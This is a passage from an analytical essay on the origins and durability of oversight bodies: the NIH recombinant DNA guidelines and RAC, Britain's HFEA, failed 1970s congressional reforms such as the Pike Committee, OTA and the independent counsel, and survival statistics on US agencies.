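On 26 July 1974, two weeks after Nixon signed the Act, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to stop some experiments. Biologists had learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into "recombinant" DNA, which they could put into bacteria. Much of this work used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg's group wanted a pause on giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance, and on linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. They also asked for a conference on the risks, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes.

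At the conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, more than 140 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries agreed on principles for containing the new organisms. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), set up in 1974, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. The guidelines matched types of experiment to levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory at level one to airlocks and protective clothing at level four. The unit of review was therefore an experiment, and a reviewer could ask whether its containment was strict enough for the organisms involved.

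The committee agreed on draft guidelines in December 1975. Its chairman telephoned Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's new director, who said he wanted a public hearing. The chairman returned to his colleagues looking crushed. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he had barely heard of the enzymes involved when he took the job, but he thought only an open process would survive the criticism to come. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

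Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations because scientists would accept them more easily and the NIH could revise them faster, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH funding. Judith Johnson told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) that other federal agencies funding the research had adopted the same guidelines and that most companies chose to comply.

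The guidelines proved hard to change because they contained no procedure for revision. They also required the NIH to approve every change to a project in advance. Fredrickson blames his own agency and the scientists, who had refused to let committees at their universities second-guess their experiments. The first revision took effect only on 2 January 1979, after thirty months. It exempted many experiments that experts now thought harmless, gave more responsibility to the universities and set out how to amend the guidelines or eventually abolish them. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also put more members of the public on the RAC and took over the power to appoint them. Fredrickson had doubts about lay members but later decided that they had calmed the politics.

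### Why Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA

Some politicians disliked the scientists' independence. Kennedy complained that the participants at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private", according to *Germ line gene editing*, a law journal article. In 1975, with two Republican cosponsors, he proposed a commission to study such discoveries, but the bill failed. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of a laboratory. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to pause their riskier work while a board of eight citizens studied it. In February 1977, the city allowed the work under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, as Time's *Doomsday* reported that spring.

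Scientists now worried that every city would write its own rules. A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could apply the guidelines to all private laboratories, and the Carter administration drafted one. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977–78. Public attention was high, the guidelines could be used as the text of a law, the administration was willing to act, and Kennedy controlled a subcommittee. Most of the conditions required by Kingdon's theory seemed to be present, but Congress passed none of the bills.

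One obstacle was that the main House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy defended the right of cities and states to have them, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978. Scientists had also organised. A House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a version of the bill, and 137 delegates to a scientific conference wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article that took their side. Opponents of the research also went to court, but in March 1978 a federal judge refused to block a study of its risks and found that the NIH had taken "a hard look" at the consequences.

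The delay helped the scientists because estimates of the danger kept falling. Infectious disease specialists, whom the NIH had consulted too little at first, thought the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Several originators of the guidelines came to think they had overstated the risk. A case based on possible future harm can weaken like this while Congress is still debating it. The supporters of the National Research Act did not face this problem because their case rested on harm that the men in Alabama had already suffered, which no later experiment could make look less serious.

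The guidelines also weakened the case for a law. Laboratories were mostly following them, and Califano asked the FDA and other regulators to use their existing powers over private research. Fredrickson presents this as an alternative to a statute, but he had an obvious interest in the argument. He had spent up to half his working hours on the dispute for over two years and thought the early bills had "medieval features".

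### How the RAC narrowed and ended

By 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe, and the RAC had less to do. In *Splicing Life*, a report on genetic engineering in humans, the President's Commission suggested that the RAC might review attempts to put DNA into patients. The RAC accepted this new task in 1983 and 1984, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. It reviewed its first gene therapy protocol in 1989.

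Gene therapy trials needed FDA approval as well as review by the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). From 1995 the FDA and the NIH decided together which protocols needed RAC review. A patient's death in 1999 brought closer scrutiny for a time. In 2013 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, recommended that the RAC review only truly novel protocols. The NIH adopted narrower criteria in 2016, and only about 1 per cent of protocols then qualified. In 2019 the NIH stopped sending protocols to the RAC and replaced it with a committee called NExTRAC, which advised on new biotechnologies but reviewed no individual trials. Its members learned in May 2025 that the government was closing it, and they met for the last time on 29 September. This history comes from Finch and Gostin's *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (2026).

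By 2019 gene therapy was an established field with its own regulator, so the RAC could plausibly stop because others were doing its job. Gostin chaired the 2013 committee, so he might be expected to hold this view. The government closed NExTRAC, by contrast, while the questions it was meant to discuss were still open. It cited efficiency, but Finch and Gostin doubt that an advisory committee could have slowed anything down much.

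The NIH guidelines are still mandatory for research the NIH funds, and a local biosafety committee checks compliance at each site. The local committees attached to federal grants survived after the national forum closed, as also happened in research on human subjects.

### Britain's licence and its fourteen-day limit

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978. IVF joins egg and sperm outside the body, so it also gave scientists human embryos to study. British law barely regulated the treatment or the research. The birth fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, except that it harmed nobody.

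In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later it recommended a public body to regulate infertility treatment and embryo research, and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos for research. In 1985 a backbencher's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority at its second reading in the House of Commons but ran out of time. Ministers were reluctant to present a matter of conscience as government policy, so they held another consultation in 1986 before publishing their proposals. Parliament passed the Act on 1 November 1990, six years after the committee reported.

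The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made it illegal to keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence can permit keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. The Act counts the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after egg and sperm are mixed. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has issued the licences since 1991.

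The licence gives the HFEA more power than the American boards have, because it also covers private clinics and privately funded research. The limit is also easier to apply than most ethical rules. An inspector can check it by comparing the dates in a laboratory's records, whereas an IRB has to judge whether knowledge is important enough to justify a risk, and two boards may reasonably disagree.

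In 1979, five years before Warnock, an American government report had already proposed the 14-day limit that Parliament later adopted. It never became US law, although scientists use it as a guide. Americans had read about the same birth and had the proposal earlier, but they did not have a government prepared to carry it through the legislature. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* describes both histories.

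Some of the people regulated by the British law also came to defend it. A clinical embryologist and a co-author wrote in the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* that the 14-day rule had given their field "absolute credibility" and allowed embryologists to work "without censure". The rule was also easier for researchers to accept in 1990 because they could not yet keep embryos alive for 14 days, so it hardly limited their work.

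The defenders proved useful in 2010, when a new coalition government trying to reduce the number of public bodies proposed to abolish the HFEA and divide its work among other regulators. Because Parliament had given the authority its duties, ministers needed legal power to move them, which allowed time for objections. Most people who answered a consultation in 2012 opposed the transfer, and in January 2013 the government decided to keep the HFEA. The UK government's *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014) described the 1990 Act as having "stood the test of time well".

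The 14-day limit has since become a real constraint. The HFEA has recommended a longer one, because researchers can increasingly sustain embryos past 14 days and might learn something valuable. Parliament had not changed the limit by June 2026, when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* set out the calls for reform. Whether a longer limit would betray the Act depends on what one thinks the Act is for. The Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the Act's primary purpose is to respect the embryo and its second is to protect patients. Warnock herself came to think it hypocritical to profess respect for something that researchers were going to destroy.

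### What the comparison supports

| | Institutional review boards | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Smaller scandals before 1966, then the Tuskegee exposure of 1972 | Scientists' own warning in 1974 | First IVF birth in 1978 |
| Legal form | Departmental policy in 1966, statute in 1974 | Agency guidelines, no statute | Statute in 1990 |
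| Leverage | Federal research money | NIH research money | A licence, without which the work is illegal |
| Unit of review | A research protocol | An experiment and its containment, later a gene therapy protocol | A clinic or research project, with a time limit for each embryo |
| Fate | About 2,300 boards in 2023 | Stopped reviewing protocols in 2019; successor last met in 2025; local committees continue | Active; survived a plan to abolish it |

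The RAC and the HFEA show that an oversight institution can begin without a scandal. Even local ethics review did not depend on Tuskegee. Swedish medical faculties set up ethics committees in the 1960s, and British and German faculties followed by the early 1970s, according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*.

A scandal may still have mattered for getting a statute through Congress. The National Research Act passed two years after the Tuskegee story, whereas the recombinant DNA bills, which were not a response to harm to any victims, failed. Britain passed a statute without a scandal, but twelve years after Louise Brown's birth. These cases are only weak evidence because there are so few of them, and because the recombinant DNA bills also faced a dispute over local powers that the National Research Act avoided. That dispute might have defeated them anyway.

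Scandal was not sufficient either. Beecher's article accused well-known researchers of serious misconduct, but Congress did nothing. Even after Tuskegee, when large majorities supported reform, the proposal for a strong national board failed.

The two American cases also overlap. Kennedy led the legislative effort on both, and the same department handled both. Berg's group wrote its letter while Congress was regulating medical research, so the scientists had a recent example of what politicians might do. Even without a scandal, scientists were under pressure. American biologists faced a patchwork of city rules and British embryologists faced a possible ban, so national rules were the more comfortable choice for both.

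The larger problem is that all three systems are well known because they were created. Warnings that led to nothing leave fewer traces, but a fair test of whether early warnings work, including those about AI, would have to count them. Mondale's hearings and the American 14-day proposal are two that historians happen to have recorded. It is also hard to judge whether oversight succeeded. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no accidental epidemic, but that may be because containment was strict or because the experiments were never dangerous enough to cause one.

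## Reforms of the same years that failed or were later abolished

Some of Congress's 1970s reforms failed or were later abandoned. The House investigated the intelligence agencies but suppressed the resulting report, and a plan to give those agencies full legal charters never got out of committee. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and let the independent counsel law expire in 1999. All four reforms came from a Congress that distrusted the presidency and wanted its own information and checks. The bodies that survived had the same origin, so this distrust can't explain why they lasted.

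### The Pike Committee

On 19 February 1975 the House voted by 286 to 120 to investigate the intelligence agencies, a much narrower margin than the Senate's 82 to 4. The House leaders appointed seven Democrats, all critical of the agencies, and the Republican leader appointed three firm supporters of them. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines 1998) describes how quickly this committee broke down. In June the *New York Times* revealed that two years earlier the CIA's director, William Colby, had briefed the committee's chairman, Lucien Nedzi, about the agency's abuses. Nedzi's fellow Democrats revolted and he resigned. The House rejected his resignation by 290 to 64, but he refused to serve. In July the House abolished the committee and set up another with thirteen members under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat. Pike had until 31 January 1976, about six months, whereas the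 Senate's Church Committee had sixteen months.

Pike concentrated on what intelligence cost and whether it worked. The head of Congress's audit office testified that he had no idea how much the CIA spent. The committee estimated that real spending on foreign intelligence was three to four times the figure given to Congress. Colby admitted that the day before the 1973 Middle East war began, the CIA had predicted there would be no war.

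The Church Committee had negotiated terms for handling secret papers, but Pike refused to let the executive branch set any and claimed that his committee could declassify documents on its own authority. His staff were mostly young and had little experience of Congress or intelligence. They once asked for every document on a series of covert operations "today, if possible".

In September the committee published part of a CIA summary from the eve of the 1973 war. The administration objected to four words, "and greater communications security", because they implied that the United States could monitor Egyptian military communications. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had already leaked the same information to two journalists who were writing a book about him. President Ford nevertheless cut the committee off from all classified documents and forbade officials to testify. He relented two weeks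 later, after Pike and the senior Republican, Robert McClory, agreed that the President would settle future disputes over publication. Pike later maintained that this promise did not cover the final report.

The CIA had about a day to review the 338-page draft. On 23 January 1976 the committee voted to publish it without substantial changes, by nine votes to four according to The New York Review of Books. (Haines gives nine to seven, but the committee had only thirteen members.) The committee needed no further permission to publish. That weekend somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times* and to Daniel Schorr of CBS, which helped the agencies to discredit the committee. On 29 January the House voted by 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the President had certified that it would not harm the CIA's intelligence activities. Pike complained that the House had voted without reading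 the report.

Schorr gave his copy to the *Village Voice*, which printed it in February. The House then voted 269 to 115 to investigate the leak, as Time reported, but never found the source. CBS suspended Schorr, and the House ethics committee decided by one vote not to cite him for contempt, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Daniel Schorr Faces Charges for Leaking Pike Committee Report*.

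Haines was the CIA's historian, and his most unflattering descriptions of the committee come from CIA officers who detested it. He is fairer about its conclusions, writing that its budget proposals "clearly were not wild and crazy recommendations". Pike's opinion of the CIA improved during the investigation because he found that it had done what the White House wanted. His committee's main proposal was a permanent House committee with sole authority over all intelligence budgets, which would have been stronger than the one the Senate set up.

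The House created a permanent committee in July 1977, and Congress passed the surveillance law a year later. Perlstein therefore went too far when he argued in The Nation that the Schorr affair and the murder of Richard Welch ensured that the investigations produced no truly meaningful reform. The quarrel did stop Pike's report and most of his recommendations. But by 1977 the Senate committee had been working for a year, which probably made it easier for the House to accept its own.

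### The charter bills

The intelligence committees next took up the most ambitious idea left over from the inquiries, a statute defining what each agency could and could not do. Senator Walter Huddleston introduced the first version in 1978. It had more than 170 pages and listed many banned or restricted activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004*, some witnesses objected that it would legitimise covert action, and others that its restrictions would hamper the agencies. The Senate committee held thirteen days of hearings, but neither chamber's committee sent the bill to the floor.

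Huddleston's second bill, introduced on 8 February 1980, relied more on oversight than on prohibitions. Its sponsors included the Democratic chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Birch Bayh, and its Republican vice-chairman, Barry Goldwater. President Carter had called for "quick passage" of a charter in his State of the Union address, and he wrote to the committee that he and its members had agreed on most of the important issues. The *Report to the Senate of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1981) describes the bill as authorising everything the agencies believed necessary. The committee heard 42 witnesses in two months, and in May it gave up on the charter.

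Sources disagree about why the Carter administration gave up on the charter. *The Agency and Hill*, the CIA's history of its dealings with Congress, says the administration withdrew its support for key sections as the legislation became more restrictive. This explanation fits the 1978 bill better than the 1980 one, which had fewer restrictions. The Texas Observer (1980), a liberal magazine, accused the administration that April of lobbying to kill the charter only three months after Carter had asked for it. It reported that Carter now wanted the CIA "unleashed".

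Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage in November 1979, and the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December. These crises made limits on the CIA less popular, but Carter asked for the charter after both had begun, and the 1978 bill had failed before either. The 1980 bill also had opponents who wanted more restrictions. The Washington Post's *Panel Accused of Rushing New Intelligence Charter* (1980) reported that critics in March accused the committee of rushing through a charter that could legitimise abuses. By loosening the bill, Huddleston had apparently lost supporters who wanted stricter limits without gaining enough new ones.

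The committee kept only the section on congressional oversight. The administration had at first opposed the section's requirement to tell the committees about covert operations in advance, but accepted the section after long negotiations. The CIA badly wanted the part that reduced the number of committees it had to tell. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980) records the committee's unanimous approval. The Senate passed what remained by 89 votes to 1 on 3 June, in a vote Voteview lists as being on a "legislative charter". A separate FBI charter, which Carter had sent to Congress in July 1979, also never became law.

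The surveillance law of 1978 came from the same scandal as the charters, and the same administration backed both. But the law dealt with only one technique, and telephone companies' refusals to cooperate gave the government a reason to want it. The charters dealt with everything at once, so anybody who disliked one provision had a reason to oppose the whole bill. Presidents could also meet some of the demand for rules with executive orders, which the Congressional Research Service says they issued partly to head off Congress.

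Passing the surveillance law early also protected it. The CIA's *Intelligence Legislation*, a memorandum apparently written in late 1980 for the incoming Reagan administration, celebrated the charters' defeat and recommended repealing the surveillance law "immediately". Opponents only had to keep the charters in committee to stop them, but repealing the surveillance law required a majority in both chambers, which they never got.

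### The Office of Technology Assessment and the Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 because members were tired of relying on the executive branch for advice about the technologies it wanted them to fund. OTA studied the likely effects of a technology and set out options without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board.

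Over two decades OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its yearly budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million, and it had up to 143 permanent staff and many contractors. These figures and the complaints below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A full study could take eighteen months or more, so some arrived after Congress had decided. Conservatives accused OTA of bias, especially after it cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, repeated the charge of bias in 1984 but also thought OTA performed an important function.

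Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own staff, won both chambers in the 1994 elections. They argued that other offices could do OTA's work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that this objection was older than OTA. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, said that OTA had "done a good job" but that Congress did not need it.

Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save OTA's work. Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts into the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million, and Hyde spoke in support. The House voted to transfer OTA's functions, but the Senate's appropriators objected that the transfer would harm the Research Service. The final law gave OTA $3.6 million to close down. Daniel Inouye, a Democratic senator, had argued unsuccessfully that the other support offices lacked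 scientists and could not replace OTA.

Congress never repealed OTA's founding statute, so reviving the office would take only money and appointments to its board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left it out. Congress has instead partly replaced OTA by building up a technology office inside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2019 GAO planned to expand that office from 49 analysts to 140. The office has no statute of its own, but in July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposed giving it a permanent basis in law. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, still argues that Congress lacks technical advice on subjects such as AI, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026).

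The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress also founded by statute, is a close comparison. The same 1974 law required Congress to set annual spending and revenue targets, as the Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals* explains, and required CBO to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve. Members use these estimates when they argue over almost every large bill. Committees could work without reading OTA reports, but without CBO they would have to find other figures or trust the President's.

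CBO has angered powerful people too. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress, it concluded that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its first years. The Republicans who took over in 1995 had promised to shrink Congress's staff, and they closed OTA that September. But they needed CBO for their argument with the President, and less than two months later they made Clinton agree to a balanced budget calculated with CBO's figures.

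### The independent counsel

In October 1973 Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. Five years later Congress created a procedure for appointing prosecutors whom a President could not easily dismiss. If the Attorney General received credible evidence that a senior official had committed a crime, the Justice Department had up to ninety days to look into it. The Attorney General then had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint an outside prosecutor, later called an independent counsel, unless the department had found no reasonable grounds to continue. The judges also defined the subject of the investigation. Only the Attorney General could remove the counsel, and only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement seven to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988).

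The law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, which it did in 1983 and 1987. The first investigation concerned a Democrat, Carter's chief of staff Hamilton Jordan, and ended without charges. The next two presidents were Republicans, so most of the targets were too. Lawrence Walsh, himself a Republican, spent more than six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. Four days before the 1992 election, Walsh's office brought a new charge against Reagan's defence secretary, with evidence that embarrassed President George H. W. Bush. Republican senators blocked renewal, and the law lapsed that December.

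Democrats restored the independent counsel law in 1994, and Clinton signed the bill. Kenneth Starr then took over an inquiry into an Arkansas land deal, which expanded to cover Clinton's false statements about his relationship with the White House intern Monica Lewinsky. The House impeached Clinton in December 1998. By then, leading members of both parties had been investigated under the law. Starr himself testified against renewing it, and it expired on 30 June 1999. Attorneys general have since appointed special counsels under the Justice Department's own regulations, without the panel of judges.

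The sunset clause made the law easier to end, but Congress had renewed the law three times, once after it had lapsed, so the clause alone does not explain why it ended. Without the clause, Congress might have repealed the law in 1999, when few members of either party wanted to keep it. Or it might have left the law in place, because voting to abolish a check on corruption looks worse than letting it expire.

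### The inspectors general

Inspectors general report to both the heads of their departments and Congress. They can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors but cannot bring charges. The 1978 Act allowed the President to dismiss them as long as he told Congress why. Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981, but their offices stayed open and he later rehired some. Congress has since required thirty days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal.

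The Act exempted the CIA, which already had an inspector general whom its director appointed and controlled. The committees that investigated the Iran affair found that the inspector general's inquiry had missed important facts. William Webster, the CIA director, opposed having an independent inspector general. In 1989 Senator David Boren won support for one with a compromise that let the director stop an investigation to protect vital security interests but required him to then tell the intelligence committees. Webster urged Bush to veto the bill, but Bush signed it. According to the CIA history, no director had used the power to stop an investigation by 2004.

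President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, including those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing thirty days of work was not irreparable harm. She also noted that Trump could dismiss them again, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Government Executive (2025).

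The ruling showed that the notice requirement could delay an inspector general's dismissal and make the President explain it, but could not prevent it. The offices themselves are harder to remove. The health department's inspector general led more than 1,600 people, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS inspector general*, and abolishing that office would take an act of Congress. The offices have therefore lasted in the first sense of durability, but a President can weaken how they use their powers by replacing their leaders.

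### Which causes the comparison eliminates

| Case | Legal form | Who needed its work | Cost to the powerful | Expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pike Committee | House resolution | The House, until the dispute over secrets | High for the White House and the agencies | 31 January 1976 | Report suppressed |
| Charter bills | Proposed statute | Agencies wanted some parts | High for the agencies | End of each Congress | Only the oversight section passed |
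| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute | Some committees, which could work without it | Low | None | Defunded in 1995 |
| Independent counsel | Statute | Congress, when the other party held the White House | Very high for both parties | Every five years | Lapsed in 1999 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Statute | Congress, for budgets and most bills | Moderate | None | Active |
| Inspectors general | Statute | Congress and department heads | Moderate | None | Active, but many dismissed in 2025 |

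Reforms could fail or be abolished despite scandal, a statute or early support from both parties. The Pike Committee and the charter bills drew on the same documented abuses as the reforms that succeeded. OTA and the independent counsel were both established by statute. The 1980 charter had senior sponsors from each party and the President's encouragement, and OTA's board had equal numbers from each party.

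The independent counsel also met two of the conditions that should help a body to keep and use its powers. Counsels could prosecute, which is about as much leverage as an overseer can have, and each investigation concerned particular allegations against particular people. The law still expired, and that leverage seems to have hastened its end. OTA was abolished even though it barely constrained the powerful. Its studies annoyed some conservatives but could not block anyone's actions. Congress can create an overseer against the wishes of the agency concerned, as it did with the CIA's inspector general. But the President signed that bill, so the example does not show that Congress can do without the President's acceptance.

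Demand for a body's work explains why CBO survived and OTA did not better than legal form or cost does. Demand here has to mean that Congress cannot carry on without the body, since committees asked OTA for studies too. Congress needs CBO because the budget law made its estimates part of Congress's routine. Members also came to rely on those estimates in disputes with the President, much as Patashnik's theory of lasting reform would predict. These two cases cannot show whether the legal routine or the members' own interest matters more, because CBO had more of both from early on.

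The cases also cannot separate the effect of the independent counsel's expiry date from the effect of the anger it caused in both parties. Doing so would require a body that hurt both parties as badly but had no sunset clause, and none of the six fits. Three possible causes of the charters' failure were all present in 1980: the breadth of the bill, the foreign crises and the President's change of mind. Breadth is the most likely, because the 1978 version failed before the crises began.

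## What statistics on agencies and laws show about survival

It is hard to separate causes that occur together in a handful of cases, so political scientists have recorded when hundreds of agencies began and ended and looked for features that the long-lived ones share. Nearly all of this work measures only whether an agency still exists.

### How to measure the risk of an ending

The average age at which agencies close is a misleading measure of how long agencies last, because it leaves out every agency that is still open, including the longest-lived. Survival analysis, which medical researchers also use, avoids this problem by counting the years an open agency has already lasted, without guessing when it will close.

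The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The chance of surviving *n* years is the product of the yearly chances of not ending:

S(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₙ*)

Suppose that 100 agencies face a constant hazard of 4 per cent a year and another 100 face 2 per cent. In the first group, 96 agencies should survive the first year. The 4 per cent risk then applies to those 96, which leaves about 92 after two years.

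| Years since founding | Survivors at 4 per cent a year | Survivors at 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 82 | 90 |
| 10 | 66 | 82 |
| 20 | 44 | 67 |
| 50 | 13 | 36 |

Cutting the yearly risk of abolition from 4 percent to 2 percent leaves about 50 percent more bodies surviving after twenty years, and almost three times as many after fifty. A feature that lowers the risk by this much can therefore matter a great deal to a body that its founders meant to be permanent.

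### Are agencies nearly immortal?

Herbert Kaufman of the Brookings Institution made the first serious count in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 and again in 1973. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15 per cent) had gone by 1973, a hazard of roughly 0.3 per cent a year. A review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, took Kaufman's answer to be yes. Most political scientists read him as saying only that agencies are very durable.

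David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found a yearly rate of termination about twelve times Kaufman's. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the federal directory, which has an appendix of agencies that have ended. He found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62 per cent, but the correct figure is 59, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reported. The main analysis has 6,477 yearly observations, so an agency's average chance of ending in a given year was about 3.9 per cent.

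Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He looked only at 1923 and 1973, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1946. The agencies in his 1923 group had also already survived for some time, in some cases for decades. Lewis adds that Kaufman covered only executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones.

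Lewis's definition of an ending, however, can overstate how often an agency's work stops. Renaming an agency or moving it whole into a larger one does not count as ending it, but changing its name, location and functions together does, even when its staff keep their jobs and some of the work goes on. When Republicans closed the National Biological Service in the 1990s, for example, most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis accepts that the government seldom gives up a task once it has the legal authority to carry it out.

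The belief that agencies last almost forever is therefore wrong about new ones. It is closer to the truth about old agencies inside departments, and closer still about the tasks that agencies perform. For an oversight body, the difference between the agency and its task matters because the task can pass to a less independent office.

### Party control and legal form

Lewis used a Cox model, which compares agencies of the same age, to estimate how much each circumstance multiplies an agency's yearly risk of ending. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, repeated the analysis on 395 of these agencies, with 227 endings. The figures below are calculated from the coefficients in the two articles. A value of 2 means that the yearly risk doubles.

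| Circumstance | Lewis | Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the founding | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Same party controls Congress and the presidency | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| War | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Republican president | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Founded by statute | 0.5, compared with any executive action | 0.4, compared with an executive order |

The agreement between the columns is weaker confirmation than it looks because both studies use largely the same agencies. Carpenter and Lewis report that their results for party control lost statistical significance when they replaced party labels with measures of ideology. Lewis's earlier results for the presidency, however, had held up after a similar change.

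Agencies are at most risk of termination when one party founded them while it controlled the whole government and the other party then wins the same control. Lewis puts the combined increase in the hazard of termination at 236 per cent, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so the published coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times that of an agency under divided government whose founding parties still hold the House and the White House. On Lewis's own survival curves, the agencies most at risk are about 20 per cent less likely to last ten years.

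In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar pattern among federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. Such programmes are often smaller than agencies, and Congress can end them without closing an office. A programme was more likely to end or shrink as the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had enacted it.

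Across hundreds of agencies, those established by statute, which are harder to abolish because a law must be repealed, had about half the risk of termination. This seems to conflict with the history of the 1970s, in which legal form did not distinguish the bodies that lasted from those that did not. But most of the bodies in that comparison had a statute, so it provides little evidence about the value of having one.

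Politics may matter more than poor performance in whether an agency survives. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies (separately managed units of ministries) between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, and their replacements performed no better.

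### Distance from the president

Congress often tries to protect an agency from presidents and later majorities. It can write detailed duties into the statute, give officials fixed terms or require seats for both parties. It can also exempt the agency from White House review of its budget, or from the president's power to reorganise departments. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies with such features last longer, again based on those created from 1946 to 1997.

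The standard theories of durable design had assumed this result without explaining it. A new majority that dislikes an agency can repeal the clauses that protect it, so Lewis asked why majorities so often leave them alone. He argues that an agency shielded from the president tends to make decisions that the middle of Congress can accept, and Congress would have to vote to abolish it. He cites Harry Truman, who argued as a senator in 1938 that an independent commission should regulate the waterways because transport "should be no political football".

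This explanation assumes that Congress decides whether an agency survives. If a President can stop an agency's work without a vote by dismissing its members or halting its spending, support from centrist members of Congress protects the agency only if Congress or the courts intervene. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, lost its quorum in 2025 even though Congress had reserved seats for both parties.

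### How the risk changes with age

Scholars disagree about how an agency's age affects its chances of survival. Anthony Downs thought young agencies were the most vulnerable because they had not yet won loyal clients. Theories of durable design suggest that an agency should be safest at first, while the coalition that founded it is still in power.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. In their model, politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or faithful to their aims, and they learn mostly from rare and embarrassing failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, they wait for more evidence before acting. If the agency goes many years without a disaster, they come to trust it.

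The data fit this shape better than a steady decline or a steady rise, but the timing of the peak is unclear. The article's abstract puts it at five years and its conclusion at twelve. A more flexible version of the analysis gives similar estimates for years two, five, twelve and nineteen. In that version, the difference between the first year and the fifth is barely significant at the 10 per cent level, so even the early rise is not firmly established. A body that has survived for three years has probably not yet passed its most dangerous period.

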